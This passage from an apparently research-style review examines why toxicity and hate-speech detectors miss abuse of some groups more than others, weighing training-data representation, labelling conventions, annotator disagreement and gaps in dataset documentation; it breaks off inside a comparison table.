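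Suvarna and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model separately on three versions of their labels, then tested each resulting model against the labels from members of the target groups. Accuracy was 75.2% after training on members' labels, 72.3% on outsiders' labels and 74.9% on a majority vote of both. Without fine-tuning, the model reached 64.3%, so most of the improvement came from training on labels for this kind of post, whoever supplied them. Of the 669 test posts, the model trained on members' labels classified about 19 more correctly than the one trained on outsiders' labels, and two more than the one trained on the majority vote.

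They also found that most existing detectors were more accurate on posts about women than on posts about other groups. Perspective's accuracy was 69.2% for women and 50.7% for Black people. But posts about women were less often toxic. In the full dataset, a detector that flagged nothing would be right on 61.5% of posts about women and 51.9% of posts about Black people. The higher accuracy for women is therefore not evidence of high recall.

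The effect of who labels the data was small in both experiments, but it could be much larger for a kind of hate that annotators consistently overlook. If a developer adds 10,000 posts about disabled people to a training set and the annotators label the condescending ones harmless, the detector becomes more likely to classify condescension as harmless. If the test set's annotators overlook the same posts, measured recall may rise even as the detector misses more of what disabled people find hateful. A labelling convention can have the same effect even when annotators recognise the abuse. The Davidson tweets, for example, have a separate label for "offensive" posts, which may have had this effect on sexist insults. The representation explanation has to include the labels as well as the number of posts, because more examples will help only if annotators label the missed hate as hate.

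There is stronger evidence that annotators overlook hate against disabled people and immigrants than that they overlook hate against women. The measured recall gaps for the first two groups are therefore more likely to be too small, though no one has estimated by how much.

### Disagreement within groups

Members of a targeted group can disagree with one another, so using them as annotators instead of outsiders does not produce a single correct answer. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, asked 21 LGBTQIA+, Black and female annotators whether they would report posts containing slurs that some members of their own group have reclaimed. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Across the questions in the study, alpha was 0.15 for the anti-gay slur, 0.06 for the anti-Black slur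 and 0.21 for the sexist slur. Chance and colleagues conclude that group membership alone does not make someone's labels a reliable standard.

Reclaimed slurs are unusually hard to rate because their meaning depends on who is speaking, and the posts often didn't show who that was. Agreement was higher in *ModelCitizens*, where alpha for group members and outsiders combined ranged from 0.30 for LGBTQ+ people to 0.47 for women. But the disabled raters in the first version of Phutane and colleagues' paper also agreed only weakly, with a kappa (a similar measure) of 0.25. Two of them rated a comment praising cochlear implants 8 out of 10 for ableism, though the researchers had classed it as non-ableist. One explained that some Deaf people would hear it as an attempt to change who they are. Sachdeva and colleagues also found that ratings varied widely among both Black and white raters.

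Members of a group may also be quicker to report harmless criticism of their own side. In *Ingroup bias is prevalent in user reports of hate and abuse online* (2025), supporters and opponents of vaccination flagged 55.3% of the abuse aimed at their own side and 49.4% of the abuse aimed at the other. They also flagged 2.8% of non-abusive criticism of their own side and 0.4% of such criticism of the other. The effect may differ for protected characteristics such as race or disability, but a higher rating from the people targeted is not necessarily more accurate.

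When members of a targeted group disagree about how to label posts, the same detector can have different recall on the same posts depending on which members rate them. This disagreement does not make outsiders' labels any better. Researchers can measure how much recall varies by calculating it separately for each rater's labels, which requires datasets that keep individual ratings instead of only the majority vote.

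## How training data could produce a recall gap

"Under-representation" can mean several things. The training data may contain few posts of any kind about disabled people. It may mention them often, but mostly in harmless posts. Or it may contain plenty of insults against disabled people but no examples of contemptuous pity. Each would lower recall, but each has a different remedy, so experiments can tell them apart.

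### Too few examples

A detector usually improves with more training examples, but each new example helps less than the one before. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, express this as a formula for a model's average error on group g:

error_g ≈ σ_g² · n_g^(−p) + τ_g² · n^(−q) + δ_g

Here n_g is the number of training examples about group g, and n is the total for all groups. The first term is the error from having too few examples about group g. Its size depends on σ_g², and the exponent p sets how fast it shrinks as n_g grows. The second term is the error from having too few examples overall, and τ_g² and q play the same roles in it. The last term, δ_g, is the error that remains no matter how much data is added. The formula applies only above some minimum number of examples per group.

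Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018) found in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* that similar curves fit false negative rates well, so the invented example below treats the error as a miss rate. Its training set has 40,000 posts, 400 of them about disabled people and 10,000 about Muslims. For both groups, σ² is 5, τ² is 10, p and q are 0.5, and the floor is 5%.

| Training data | Own-group term | Total-data term | Floor | Miss rate |
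|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disabled people, 400 posts | 25.0% | 5.0% | 5% | 35.0% |
| Disabled people, 800 posts | 17.7% | 5.0% | 5% | 27.7% |
| Muslims, 10,000 posts | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5% | 15.0% |
| Muslims, 20,000 posts | 3.5% | 4.5% | 5% | 13.0% |

Adding 400 posts about disabled people cuts the miss rate for that group by seven points. Adding 10,000 posts about Muslims cuts the miss rate by two points for Muslims and half a point for disabled people. With unlimited posts about both groups, the gap would disappear, but if the floor for disabled people were 20% instead of 5%, a gap of 15 points would remain.

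Rolf and colleagues also derived the best mix of training data for minimizing the average error over all posts. Each group's share of the data should be proportional to (γ_g · σ_g²)^(1/(p+1)), where γ_g is the group's share of real posts. With p = 0.5 and the same σ² for everyone, a group that makes up 1% of real posts should make up about 4.5% of the training data. Small groups should therefore be overrepresented in the training data even if the developer gives no weight to fairness.

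Rolf and colleagues fitted the formula to five datasets, none of which concerns toxicity, and the results varied widely. Doubling a group's own examples would shrink the own-group term by about 28% for photos of animals. In the only text dataset, book reviews, it would shrink the term by about 5% for history books and 1% for fantasy. The estimates are unstable, and Rolf and colleagues warn against reading them too literally.

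More data can also make a model worse. In a collection of 16,965 skin lesion images, 7,401 came from one study in which every lesion was benign. Leaving that study out raised the AUC on the other images from 0.890 to 0.905. A large batch of only harmless posts could similarly make a toxicity detector worse.

Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) ran a more direct test on Civil Comments in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* They fine-tuned BERT on training sets of equal size in which the share of comments that mention a topic ranged from 0% to 100%. They then measured balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of harmless comments that the detector passes, separately for comments that mention the topic and comments that don't. When the training set went from containing none of the tested kind to containing only that kind, balanced accuracy, averaged over the two kinds, rose by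 9.4 points for sexual orientation, 3.7 for race, 3.1 for religion and 2.3 for gender, compared with 0.8 for a random split of the comments. When they retrained only the model's last layer, the mix of comments made almost no difference.

Their explanation is that a group needs its own examples only if the model represents posts about it differently from other posts. They proved that when only the last layer is trained, changing the mix of groups in the training data changes a group's accuracy by at most 2ε plus the change in overall accuracy. Here ε is the total variation distance between the model's representations of two groups' posts with the same label. It is 0 if the representations have identical distributions and 1 if they never overlap.

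The small effect for gender suggests that having few comments about women would do limited harm, because BERT can apply much of what it learns from other comments. But the experiment did not cover disability or immigration, and balanced accuracy can stay the same when recall changes. The two topics with the largest effects, sexual orientation and race, also have the highest share of toxic comments (26% each, against 15% for gender and 13% for religion). Changing the number of comments about these topics therefore also changed how often each topic appeared with toxicity in the training data, which can affect recall by itself.

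### Bias, variance and noise

Chen and colleagues split a group's error by cause. Suppose a developer trains the same kind of detector many times, each time on a different random sample of the same size, and lets the detectors vote on every post. Variance is the error that arises when a single detector departs from the majority vote. Bias is the error that arises when the vote itself differs from the best possible prediction. Noise is what remains because even the best prediction from the text sometimes disagrees with the label. For false negative rates,

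miss rate_g = noise_g + bias_g + variance_g,

and the gap between groups A and B is

|(noise_A − noise_B) + (bias_A − bias_B) + (variance_A − variance_B)|.

Variance counts as negative on posts where the vote is wrong, since a detector that departs from a wrong vote makes the right prediction.

Adding more examples of the same kind reduces variance. Reducing bias requires a more flexible model, and reducing noise requires information that the text lacks, such as the earlier messages in a conversation. In Rolf and colleagues' formula, bias and noise make up most of the error floor. A developer can estimate variance by retraining on random subsets of the data, but bias and noise are hard to separate.

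Chen and colleagues tested the effect of more training data on models that used census data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. When they increased the training set from 1,000 people to 10,000, the gap in false negative rates between men and women fell by 40%. They estimated that a gap of about four percentage points would remain with unlimited data.

Group size was a poor guide to error in another of their tests, which predicted deaths in intensive care from clinical notes. Hispanic patients had the lowest error of five ethnic groups, although they made up only 3.4% of the sample and white patients made up 70.8%. By analogy, a detector may easily catch attacks on a group that is rare in its training data if those attacks use a few standard phrases.

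Chen and colleagues explicitly leave biased labels out of their analysis, which matters for hate speech. If annotators disagree about condescending posts, the disagreement appears as noise. But if they always label such posts harmless, the best prediction of the label is "harmless" and the measured noise is zero, so the split does not reveal the mislabeling.

### Groups that the data links to toxicity

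Detectors can also learn to treat a group's name as a sign of toxicity. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, counted identity terms in 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments.

Log-odds show what this does to a score. The log-odds of a probability P are ln(P / (1 − P)), which is 0 at 50%, positive above it and negative below it. They are convenient because independent pieces of evidence add up. A simple detector calculates

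log-odds for the post = overall log-odds + weight of the name + weight of the other words,

where the weight of the name is ln(share of toxic comments with the name / share of harmless comments with the name). The weights below are calculated from Dixon and colleagues' counts, assuming that 9.6% of the comments are toxic, as in their test set.

| Term | Share of toxic comments | Share of all comments | Weight |
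|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% | +2.5 |
| muslim | 0.2% | 0.1% | +0.8 |
| transgender | 0.04% | 0.02% | +0.8 |
| black | 0.7% | 0.6% | +0.2 |
| feminist | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.0 |
| heterosexual | 0.02% | 0.03% | −0.4 |
| bisexual | 0.01% | 0.03% | −1.2 |

The word "gay" raises the score of any comment that contains it, and "bisexual" lowers it, regardless of the other words. Weights based on the smallest counts are unreliable; the one for "bisexual", for example, depends on roughly one toxic comment. The published counts include no term for women, disabled people or immigrants.

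In Civil Comments, Borkan and colleagues report that 13.7% of the 53,429 comments mentioning women are toxic, compared with 28.4% of the 10,997 mentioning gay people and 8.0% of all comments. The table shows how these rates would affect a simple detector with a threshold of 0.5, and adds an invented group whose mentions are toxic 3% of the time. The other words in a comment are equally informative for every group. On average, they add 2 to the log-odds of toxicity if the comment is toxic and subtract 2 if it is harmless, with a standard deviation of 2 in both cases.

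| Group mentioned | Toxic share | Starting log-odds | Score if the other words add 1.5 | Recall | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gay people | 28.4% | −0.93 | 0.64 | 70% | 7% |
| Women | 13.7% | −1.84 | 0.42 | 53% | 3% |
| Invented group | 3.0% | −3.48 | 0.12 | 23% | 0.3% |

The detector flags a comment about gay people but not a comment about women with the same wording. The AUC within each group is 0.92, so the whole recall gap comes from applying one threshold to groups with different baseline scores.

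Recall is lower for women than for gay people, even though the dataset mentions women almost five times as often and contains more than twice as many toxic comments that mention them (about 7,300 against 3,100). If recall depended only on the number of examples, it should be higher for women. However, these figures count mentions, and as *Quantifying disparities in intimate partner violence* (2021) points out, a toxic comment that mentions a group does not necessarily attack it.

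Reichert, Qiu and Bayrooti (2020), in *Reading Between the Demographic Lines*, found that 14.9% of the Civil Comments that mention any identity are toxic, compared with 6.8% of those that mention none. Most group names therefore raise the toxicity score, and the recall gap arises because some raise it more than others. Which names raise it most depends on the dataset. In *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025), 75% of the examples about Black people are toxic, compared with 33% of those about Native Americans.

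More data with the same mix of labels would not close the gap in this example, because the detector's scores are already accurate probabilities for every group. Chen and colleagues cite a proof that, unless predictions are perfect, such scores cannot also give equal false negative and false positive rates across groups whose shares of toxic text differ.

Changing the mix of labels has the same effect as moving the threshold. Duchêne, Jamet and colleagues (2023), in *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset*, kept only a tenth of the harmless comments for training. Their BERT-type models had recall of about 0.9 across six kinds of toxicity, but precision of 0.3 to 0.4. In the simple detector, the same step adds ln 10, or 2.3, to every comment's log-odds. Recall rises to 95% for gay people and 89% for women, which shrinks the gap from 17 points to 6. But the detector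 also flags 38% of the harmless comments about gay people and 22% of those about women.

Real detectors also take word order and context into account, so a name's weight can vary from sentence to sentence. Dixon and colleagues argue that a model with too few examples won't learn these distinctions and will rely on the name instead, so scarcity can strengthen the association. They also found that toxic comments tend to be short, and Borkan and colleagues report that the imbalance between identity terms was greatest in short comments. The very short sentences in HateCheck may therefore exaggerate a name's effect in longer posts.

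If this account is right, groups with high recall should also have many false alarms. Duchêne and colleagues found that all their models did worse on harmless comments about Black, gay, Muslim and white people than on those about other groups. Perspective's results on GPT-HateCheck and the score shifts that Jin and colleagues measured on templates also fit this prediction.

### Missing kinds of hate

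A dataset can contain many attacks on a group and still omit the kinds that a detector later misses. Suppose 40% of the hate against disabled people is insults and 60% is contemptuous pity, and the detector catches 90% of the insults but only 20% of the pity. Its overall recall is 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 20% = 48%. If more training examples of insults raise recall on insults to 95%, overall recall rises only to 50%, whereas if examples of pity raise recall on pity to 60%, overall recall rises to 72%.

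The number of posts about a group is a misleading measure of how well the training data represents it. Posts from the same source will keep omitting the same kinds of hate, so a learning curve fitted to them will level off at an error rate that looks permanent. For example, a detector trained on hostile posts about immigrants may learn to recognise slurs but still miss the claim that immigrants drain the economy. In *Something Just Like TRuST*, the most common toxic words and phrases are slurs, profanities and general insults such as "stupid" and "idiot". Disabled people have the fewest examples of any group it covers, so those examples may be both too few and too similar.

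Chen and colleagues suggest finding such holes by dividing the test data into clusters and looking for those where the gap is unusually large. In their income data, the model missed 41% of high-earning women in executive or managerial jobs and 16% of high-earning men in those jobs. In all other jobs, it missed 54% of high-earning women and 46% of high-earning men. For hate speech, the clusters could be types of attack, such as threats, pity and economic claims.

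Kinds of hate missing from the training data could explain gaps that appear only in sentences more varied than templates, but they cannot explain a gap on the templates themselves. They may explain the part of Perspective's gap between Muslims and immigrants that remained after Jin and colleagues corrected for the group's name, although sentences that are harder for other reasons would produce the same pattern.

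### Causes other than representation

Labelling conventions can produce a recall gap even when every group has the same number and variety of examples. Suppose annotators call 45% of a set of sexist insults hateful and the rest merely offensive, but call 55% of equally harsh insults against Muslims hateful. If nothing in the wording predicts which label a post received, a well-trained detector will score the sexist insults near 0.45 and the anti-Muslim ones near 0.55, and doubling the data would not change either score. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector will miss almost all the sexist insults and catch almost all the anti-Muslim ones.

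Labels can depend on who rates the posts. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) reports that the odds of rating a comment toxic were 1.64 times as high for LGBTQ+ participants as for others. Women and men did not differ significantly, so annotators' gender is an unlikely cause of the recall gap for women. But that comparison covers comments of all kinds, and women may still judge sexist comments differently from men.

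Groups may also differ in how much of the hate against them is implicit. If a detector catches 90% of explicit hate and 40% of implicit hate regardless of the target, its recall will be 80% for a group when 20% of the hate against it is implicit, and 55% when 70% is. Comparing groups only on equally implicit posts would remove this gap. If a difference remained, a likelier cause would be kinds of hate particular to one group.

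Finally, testing a toxicity detector on hate speech may lower its recall more for some groups than for others. If attacks on immigrants take the form of calm economic claims more often than attacks on Muslims do, and those claims don't count as toxic, recall will be lower for immigrants even if the detector follows its training labels exactly. Adding more such claims to the training data, labelled by the same standard, would make the detector more confident that they are not toxic.

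### What each account predicts

In the table, added examples keep the old labelling rules and the same mix of content. Relabelling means applying the test's definition of hate to the existing posts. Rebalancing means giving each group the same ratio of hateful to harmless posts without changing the group's total number of posts. The last column covers lowering the threshold only for the group with low recall.

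| Cause of the gap | Add examples | Relabel | Rebalance | Lower the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too few examples | Recall rises, then levels off | Little change | Little change | Recall rises, with many false alarms |
| Name linked to harmless posts | Little change | Gap shrinks only if the hateful share rises | Gap shrinks | Gap closes without excess false alarms |
| Missing kinds of hate | Little change | Little change | Little change | Recall rises, with many false alarms |
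| Labels or purpose differ from the test's | No gain, or a loss | Recall rises | Little change | Recall rises, with more flags on posts that are only rude |
| More implicit hate | Small gain | Little change | Little change | Recall rises, with many false alarms |

These are tendencies, and several causes can operate at once. For example, a group with few training examples may also have a name that appears mostly in harmless posts.

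If adding hateful posts about disabled people to the training data raised recall, the result would fit three of the explanations, because the new posts would increase the number of examples, strengthen the link between the group's name and hate, and might supply missing kinds of attack. Adding only harmless posts about disabled people, as Dixon and colleagues did for other groups to reduce false alarms, would be more informative. Recall should hold steady or improve if the detector had too few examples about the group, but it should fall if the score depends mainly on the name's association with hate.

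## What dataset papers record about the groups targeted

Researchers need to count the training posts about each group before they can test whether a detector misses hate against disabled people because its training data contained too little of it. Nobody has published such a count for ToxDect-RoBERTa, the detector with the widest recall gap on GPT-HateCheck. *Large Scale Crowdsourcing and Characterization of Twitter Abusive Behavior* (Founta, Djouvas and colleagues, 2018), which describes the detector's training tweets, gives no distribution of target groups, so Jin and colleagues could not use it to check their hypothesis.

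### The labels in the Founta dataset

Founta and colleagues gave annotators a definition of hate speech that listed race, religion, ethnic origin, sexual orientation, disability and gender, then had them label each tweet as abusive, hateful, normal or spam. Annotators who chose "hateful" had presumably noticed which group the tweet attacked, but the researchers did not ask them to record it. The paper has much more detail on the annotators than on the groups targeted. For example, it reports that two thirds of the annotators were men and 48% came from Venezuela.

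The sampling method gives some idea of which kinds of hate the dataset contains, but not which groups it covers. Founta and colleagues started with 32 million tweets from eleven days in spring 2017 and chose seven eighths of their 80,000 tweets at random. Abuse is rare in random tweets, so they took the remaining eighth from tweets with strongly negative sentiment and at least one offensive word. Almost half the annotations in this part were "abusive" or "hateful", compared with about 4% in a random sample of the same size. Condescending tweets with no offensive words could enter the dataset only through the random part, so it probably contains few of them about any group.

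### A review of 492 datasets

Many other datasets have the same gap. Yu, Sen and colleagues (2024), in *The Unseen Targets of Hate*, searched three academic databases for papers that introduced new datasets of hateful, abusive or toxic text. They found 2,533 papers and kept 341 after screening. Those 341 papers introduced 492 datasets, the latest in March 2022.

Yu and colleagues distinguish between conceptualised, operationalised and detected targets. Conceptualised targets are the groups researchers name when they define hate. Operationalised targets are the groups they build into their sampling or labelling, for instance by searching for misogynistic words or giving annotators a "women" label. Detected targets are the groups that appear in the posts. Suppose researchers define hate as attacks on race, gender or religion but label only sexism, and their posts also contain attacks on left-wing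 politicians. Race and religion are then conceptualised but not operationalised, and political affiliation is only a detected target.

Yu and colleagues found no target group in either the definition or the procedure for 36% of the datasets. Race appears in 38%, gender in 35%, religion in 32%, sexuality in 22% and political affiliation in 19%, while disability, age and social class are rare. Race is the most common target in English datasets, gender in Spanish and French ones, and religion in Arabic ones.

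These percentages overstate how much is known about the targets of individual posts. They count datasets rather than posts, and they combine conceptualised and operationalised targets because the reviewers often found the two hard to tell apart. A dataset can therefore be counted as covering disability because its definition of hate mentions it, even if none of its posts attack disabled people.

In 15 widely cited English datasets, the groups named in the definitions often differ from the groups labelled in the data. Only three datasets have labels for exactly the groups they define. Seven name groups in their definitions but have no labels for them. Annotators for these seven often read a list of protected groups but recorded only whether a post was hateful. Two datasets have labels for more groups than their definitions include. One of these began as a study of hate against immigrants,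 and its makers added a label for politicians after finding many posts about politicians. The remaining three neither define nor label any targets.

Of the 12 datasets with any named targets, only five had built them into the sampling or labelling. If the same proportion held for the whole review, about 130 of the 492 datasets, or roughly a quarter, would have done so. This is a rough guess, since Yu and colleagues chose the 15 for convenience. Outsiders often can't supply the missing information themselves. Yu and colleagues could obtain only 230 of the 492 datasets, because the makers of the others had not shared them or the links no longer worked.

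Yu and colleagues also searched the hateful posts in the 15 datasets for words associated with 11 kinds of group. Where researchers had named their targets, a single category that they had not named could account for up to 16% of the posts. Groups that researchers had only defined were often scarce or absent, and Yu and colleagues cite the Founta tweets as an example. Groups that researchers had also labelled appeared more often. Yu and colleagues suspect that labelling keeps a group in researchers' minds throughout the work. However, researchers who label attacks on women have probably also searched for such attacks, which would produce the same pattern.

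Two newer reviews suggest that documentation is still incomplete. *Web(er) of Hate* (Wang, Caines and Hutchings, 2025) found no definition of hate for 23 of 135 datasets. Of the definitions it found, 60% specified the grounds for hate, such as identity or group membership. *HatePRISM* (Rizwan, Yimam and colleagues, 2025) found a clear definition in only 66% of 38 dataset papers.

### Why target labels are missing

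Yu and colleagues suggest that cost is one reason for not recording the target, since an extra question takes annotators more time. But for the Founta tweets, the cost would have been small. Founta and colleagues initially paid five cents for ten tweets and had five people label each tweet. At that rate, 400,000 judgements cost about $2,000. About 18.5% of the judgements were "abusive" or "hateful", so asking about the target only in those cases would have added about $370 if the question had cost as much as a full judgement. Trained annotators cost far more, so the expense may be an obstacle for datasets that rely on them.

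Many developers also want only a yes-or-no answer. Wang and colleagues classified 34 of their 135 datasets as plain yes-or-no tasks. Another 54 arrange their labels in a hierarchy, and 43 of these begin with a yes-or-no question. If annotators see the question about targets only after answering "yes", harmless posts get no group label. Researchers then can't tell whether a group's name appears mostly in hateful or harmless posts, and therefore whether a detector could have learned to treat the name as a sign of hate.

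A post can also attack several groups at once. In 24 of the datasets, annotators must choose exactly one of several labels. If the labels are "racist" and "sexist", abuse of a Black woman is counted under only one of them, so the other count is too low. *ParsHate* (2026), a Persian dataset, avoids this by allowing several targets per tweet. But targets are hard to identify. Agreement between its annotators (kappa) was 0.69 on whether a tweet was hateful, 0.60 on the category of its target and 0.58 on whether the target was implicit. The dataset's target categories are gender, political identification, religion, nationality, ethnicity and "other", so attacks on disabled people would count as "other".

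Privacy is a further obstacle. If a post insults a named person for being gay or disabled, a target label makes that information easier to find. Hartmann and colleagues warn that fuller records increase the personal data held about authors, targets and annotators, and that these people are often the least able to bear the risk. Some researchers protect authors by publishing only post IDs, so that a post disappears from the dataset when its author or the platform deletes it. Platforms are more likely to delete hateful posts than harmless ones, so a copy downloaded years later will probably contain too little hate, especially against the groups for which the platform removed abuse most reliably.

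### Datasets that record the groups

Some large datasets do have group labels, but their categories differ. In Civil Comments, which Borkan and colleagues introduced, about 450,000 of nearly two million comments are labeled for the identities they mention. Annotators answered questions such as "What genders are referenced in the comment?", and each identity's score is the share of annotators who selected it, according to Duchêne and colleagues. The options included "transgender" and four types of disability, but nothing for immigrants. The labels record which groups a comment mentions, not whether it attacks them. Because people mention women in all kinds of conversation, the labels probably overstate how much of the toxicity in Civil Comments is aimed at women.

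*HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020) lists the Davidson and Founta datasets, which were used to train the two BERT detectors in the HateCheck study, as having no labels for the groups targeted. For its own 20,148 posts from Twitter and Gab, three annotators per post selected the groups attacked, and a group was accepted if at least two of them chose it. The options combined refugees and immigrants and did not include disabled people. Trans people are also missing, because Mathew and colleagues had removed the rarer categories of gender and sexual orientation.

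They also dropped any group with fewer than 100 posts, or about 0.5% of the dataset, which left ten groups. Rules like this make statistics on the remaining groups more reliable, but they remove the groups most likely to have too few examples. The dataset has no label for disability, but one of the three words that annotators most often highlighted as a reason for calling a post offensive was a slur for people with learning disabilities. People often use it to insult someone who is not disabled, so without the label there is no way to tell how many of the posts containing it attack disabled people.

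The Measuring Hate Speech corpus, which Sachdeva and colleagues used to study annotators' strictness, has the most detailed categories. It accompanies *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020). Its labels cover the groups a comment is directed at or about. They distinguish trans women from trans men and undocumented immigrants from other immigrants, and they include several types of disability.

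| Dataset | What the labels record | Trans people | Disabled people | Immigrants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, Founta | No group labels | None | None | None |
| Civil Comments | Groups mentioned | Own label | Four labels | None |
| HateXplain | Groups attacked | None | None | Combined with refugees |
| Measuring Hate Speech | Groups attacked or discussed | Several labels | Several labels | Several labels |

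Detectors often miss abuse of women, trans people, disabled people and immigrants. All three datasets with group labels cover women, but each of the other groups lacks a label in either Civil Comments or HateXplain. A test of the representation explanation that uses only one of those two datasets therefore leaves out at least one of these groups.

Broad categories can also hide a shortage of examples for some groups. A dataset with 1,000 posts under "gender" may seem to cover gender well even if 970 of them attack women and only 30 attack trans people.

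### Perspective's undocumented annotation

Outsiders cannot read a closed system's training posts. Hartmann and colleagues found that Jigsaw had not documented its annotators' demographics, data sources or labelling procedures, although part of the annotation scheme is public. They describe Perspective's disparities as "measurable but not explicable". For example, Perspective flags African American English too often. The cause could be the annotators, their instructions or the comments they labelled, and outside tests cannot show which.

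The same is true of Perspective's low recall for hate against disabled people on GPT-HateCheck, which could be due to too few comments about them or to condescension not being labeled as toxic.

Perspective can also miss hate for reasons unrelated to its training data. Hartmann and colleagues report that it scored only the first 501 characters of each text, a limit missing from its published documentation. An insult after that point would not affect the score. This limit cannot explain the gaps on short test sentences, but it could affect comparisons of real comments if attacks on some groups tend to be longer.

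Researchers dispute even what the scores mean. Goyal and colleagues treated them as comparable to the share of raters who would call a comment toxic. Hartmann and colleagues disagree because Jigsaw scaled the scores on a set that was half toxic and half harmless, unlike real discussions.

None of this shows that Perspective was worse than its rivals. Jigsaw published model cards, technical papers, datasets and its own evaluations of bias, and Hartmann and colleagues point out that critics have much less to examine in other closed systems. But the public datasets are no substitute for the training data. Civil Comments has about two million comments, while the training data for the version of Perspective that Lees and colleagues described in 2022 had 38 million labelled records.

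Hartmann and colleagues want Jigsaw to release its model versions for each language, its annotation guidelines and the remaining score distributions before Perspective closes. The guidelines could show whether annotators were supposed to label condescension as toxic. The request does not include the training comments, so outsiders still could not count the examples about each group.

Detoxify, a widely used open detector, was trained on three public Jigsaw datasets, so anyone can examine its training examples. OpenAI's moderation endpoint is closed. Anyone can download the weights of models such as Llama Guard, but can't tell from them how many training examples concerned each group.

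### Counting the groups afterwards

Researchers can add target labels to an existing dataset if they have the text. This was difficult at first for the Founta tweets because the original release contained only tweet IDs and labels, and Founta and colleagues later noted that some tweets could no longer be downloaded. The updated release, *Public Dataset for "Large Scale Crowdsourcing and Characterization of Twitter Abusive Behavior"* (2020), includes a restricted file with the text of about 100,000 tweets. The file gives each tweet's majority label and the number of annotators who chose it, but no target group.

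A small team with access to this file could make a first check of Jin and colleagues' hypothesis by reading a random 500 of the toxic tweets that ToxDect-RoBERTa learned from. If 30 of them attacked disabled people, the estimated share would be 6%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4% to 8%. That would be precise enough to show whether disabled people are much rarer as targets than, say, Muslims. If the shares were similar, a simple shortage of examples would be an unlikely explanation for the low recall, though finding a shortage would not prove that it was the cause.

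Searching for keywords is faster but much less reliable. Yu and colleagues checked their dictionary on 33 posts, three for each kind of group. The dictionary matched the right target in 21 of them (64%), although they report an average precision of 68%. With so few posts, the true precision could be from about 47% to 78%. They did not measure the dictionary's recall, the share of posts about a group that it finds.

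The dictionary's word lists suggest that its recall varies between groups. The gender list includes ordinary words such as "women" and "girls", but the disability list contains only insults, one of which combines "liberal" with a disability slur and is usually aimed at political opponents. A search would therefore find "Women are a burden" but not "Disabled people are a burden". The dictionary also puts trans people under gender and "illegal immigrants" under nationality, so its totals can't show how many posts attack either group. Yu and colleagues say that age and body image are hard to capture with words, and their age list includes "karen" and "hitler".

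Differences in recall can make a group look scarcer than it is. If a dictionary's precision and recall for a group are known, then

estimated number of posts = posts flagged × precision / recall.

The figures below are invented.

| | Muslims | Disabled people |
|---|---|---|
| Posts the dictionary flags | 400 | 120 |
| Precision | 90% | 50% |
| Recall | 80% | 20% |
| Estimated number of posts | 450 | 300 |

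The dictionary flags more than three times as many posts about Muslims, but the real ratio is 1.5 to 1. To correct for this, researchers must also read a random sample of the posts the dictionary did not flag.

A language model could find more of the posts that keywords miss, including indirect references to a group, but its mistakes may also depend on the group. If a model labelling a training set sometimes treated hate against women as dislike of one individual, as Hy4 did in Wang and Song's test, the count for women would be too low. Researchers would need to compare the model's labels with human labels separately for each group, though the *ParsHate* results suggest that the human labels would be uncertain too.

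### Documentation standards and EU law

Dataset makers should ideally record the targeted groups when they create the dataset. In 2018, Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed data statements, structured descriptions that cover why researchers chose the texts, what variety of language they contain, and who wrote and annotated them. Data statements have no separate entry for the groups that the texts attack, although the section on the texts' characteristics could include them. In the same year, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets, which are lists of questions for dataset makers. One question is whether the dataset identifies any subpopulations and, if so, how they are distributed. The makers of a dataset without target labels can answer "no" and still have a complete datasheet.

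Both standards are voluntary, and many researchers leave out recommended information. Data statements should include annotators' demographics, but Wang and colleagues found none for 78 of their 135 datasets. Datasheets should state what a dataset is suitable for, but Rizwan and colleagues found recommendations on use in only one of 38 papers, although 29 of those papers date from 2019 or later. For research on recall gaps, the most useful addition would be a table of how many hateful and harmless posts there are about each group. It would show how many examples a detector had and how strongly the data linked the group's name to hate.

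EU law does not require such a table. Under the AI Act, providers of general-purpose AI models must publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's template for this summary covers sources, such as public datasets, licensed material, websites and user data, but not the groups the texts discuss or attack. A classifier that can only score comments is not a general-purpose model, so its developer does not have to publish a summary.

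The Digital Services Act covers the use of detectors rather than their training. Platforms must report indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. The largest platforms must break these indicators down by official EU language, but not by target group. The Act also does not explicitly require separate figures for missed hate and harmless posts removed. A platform could therefore meet the requirement with an overall error rate that hides a large recall gap.

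Measuring recall by group on live posts would also take a lot of work. About 0.7% of the random tweets that Tonneau and colleagues studied were hateful. At that rate, moderators would have to read about 14,000 random posts to find 100 hateful ones, and about 700,000 to find 100 that attack a group that receives 2% of the hate. Reading more of the high-scoring posts would reduce the work, but moderators would still need to sample low-scoring posts, where most of the misses are. It would take much less work to require platforms to run their detectors on a shared test set with target labels and publish the recall for each group. The results would depend on how closely the test posts resembled real ones, and developers could train their detectors on the test set unless its posts were secret.

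## Whether the make-up of known datasets matches the misses

In its simplest form, the representation explanation predicts that a detector will have the lowest recall for the groups with the fewest hateful examples in its training data. Yu and colleagues published figures that allow a rough check. They searched the hateful posts in 15 datasets for words associated with different kinds of group. Two of these datasets were used to train detectors whose misses are known. Founta and colleagues collected one, and *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language* (Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues, 2017) introduced the other.

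### Shares and misses side by side

The shares in the table are Yu and colleagues' figures for posts labelled hateful. ToxDect-RoBERTa's recall is from GPT-HateCheck. The accuracies of the two BERT detectors are from HateCheck and cover harmless sentences as well as hateful ones.

| Target group (search category) | Founta share | ToxDect-RoBERTa recall | BERT (Founta) accuracy | Davidson share | BERT (Davidson) accuracy |
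|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women (gender) | 11% | 25% | 52% | 23% | 35% |
| Trans people (gender) | in the 11% | 35% | 69% | in the 23% | 69% |
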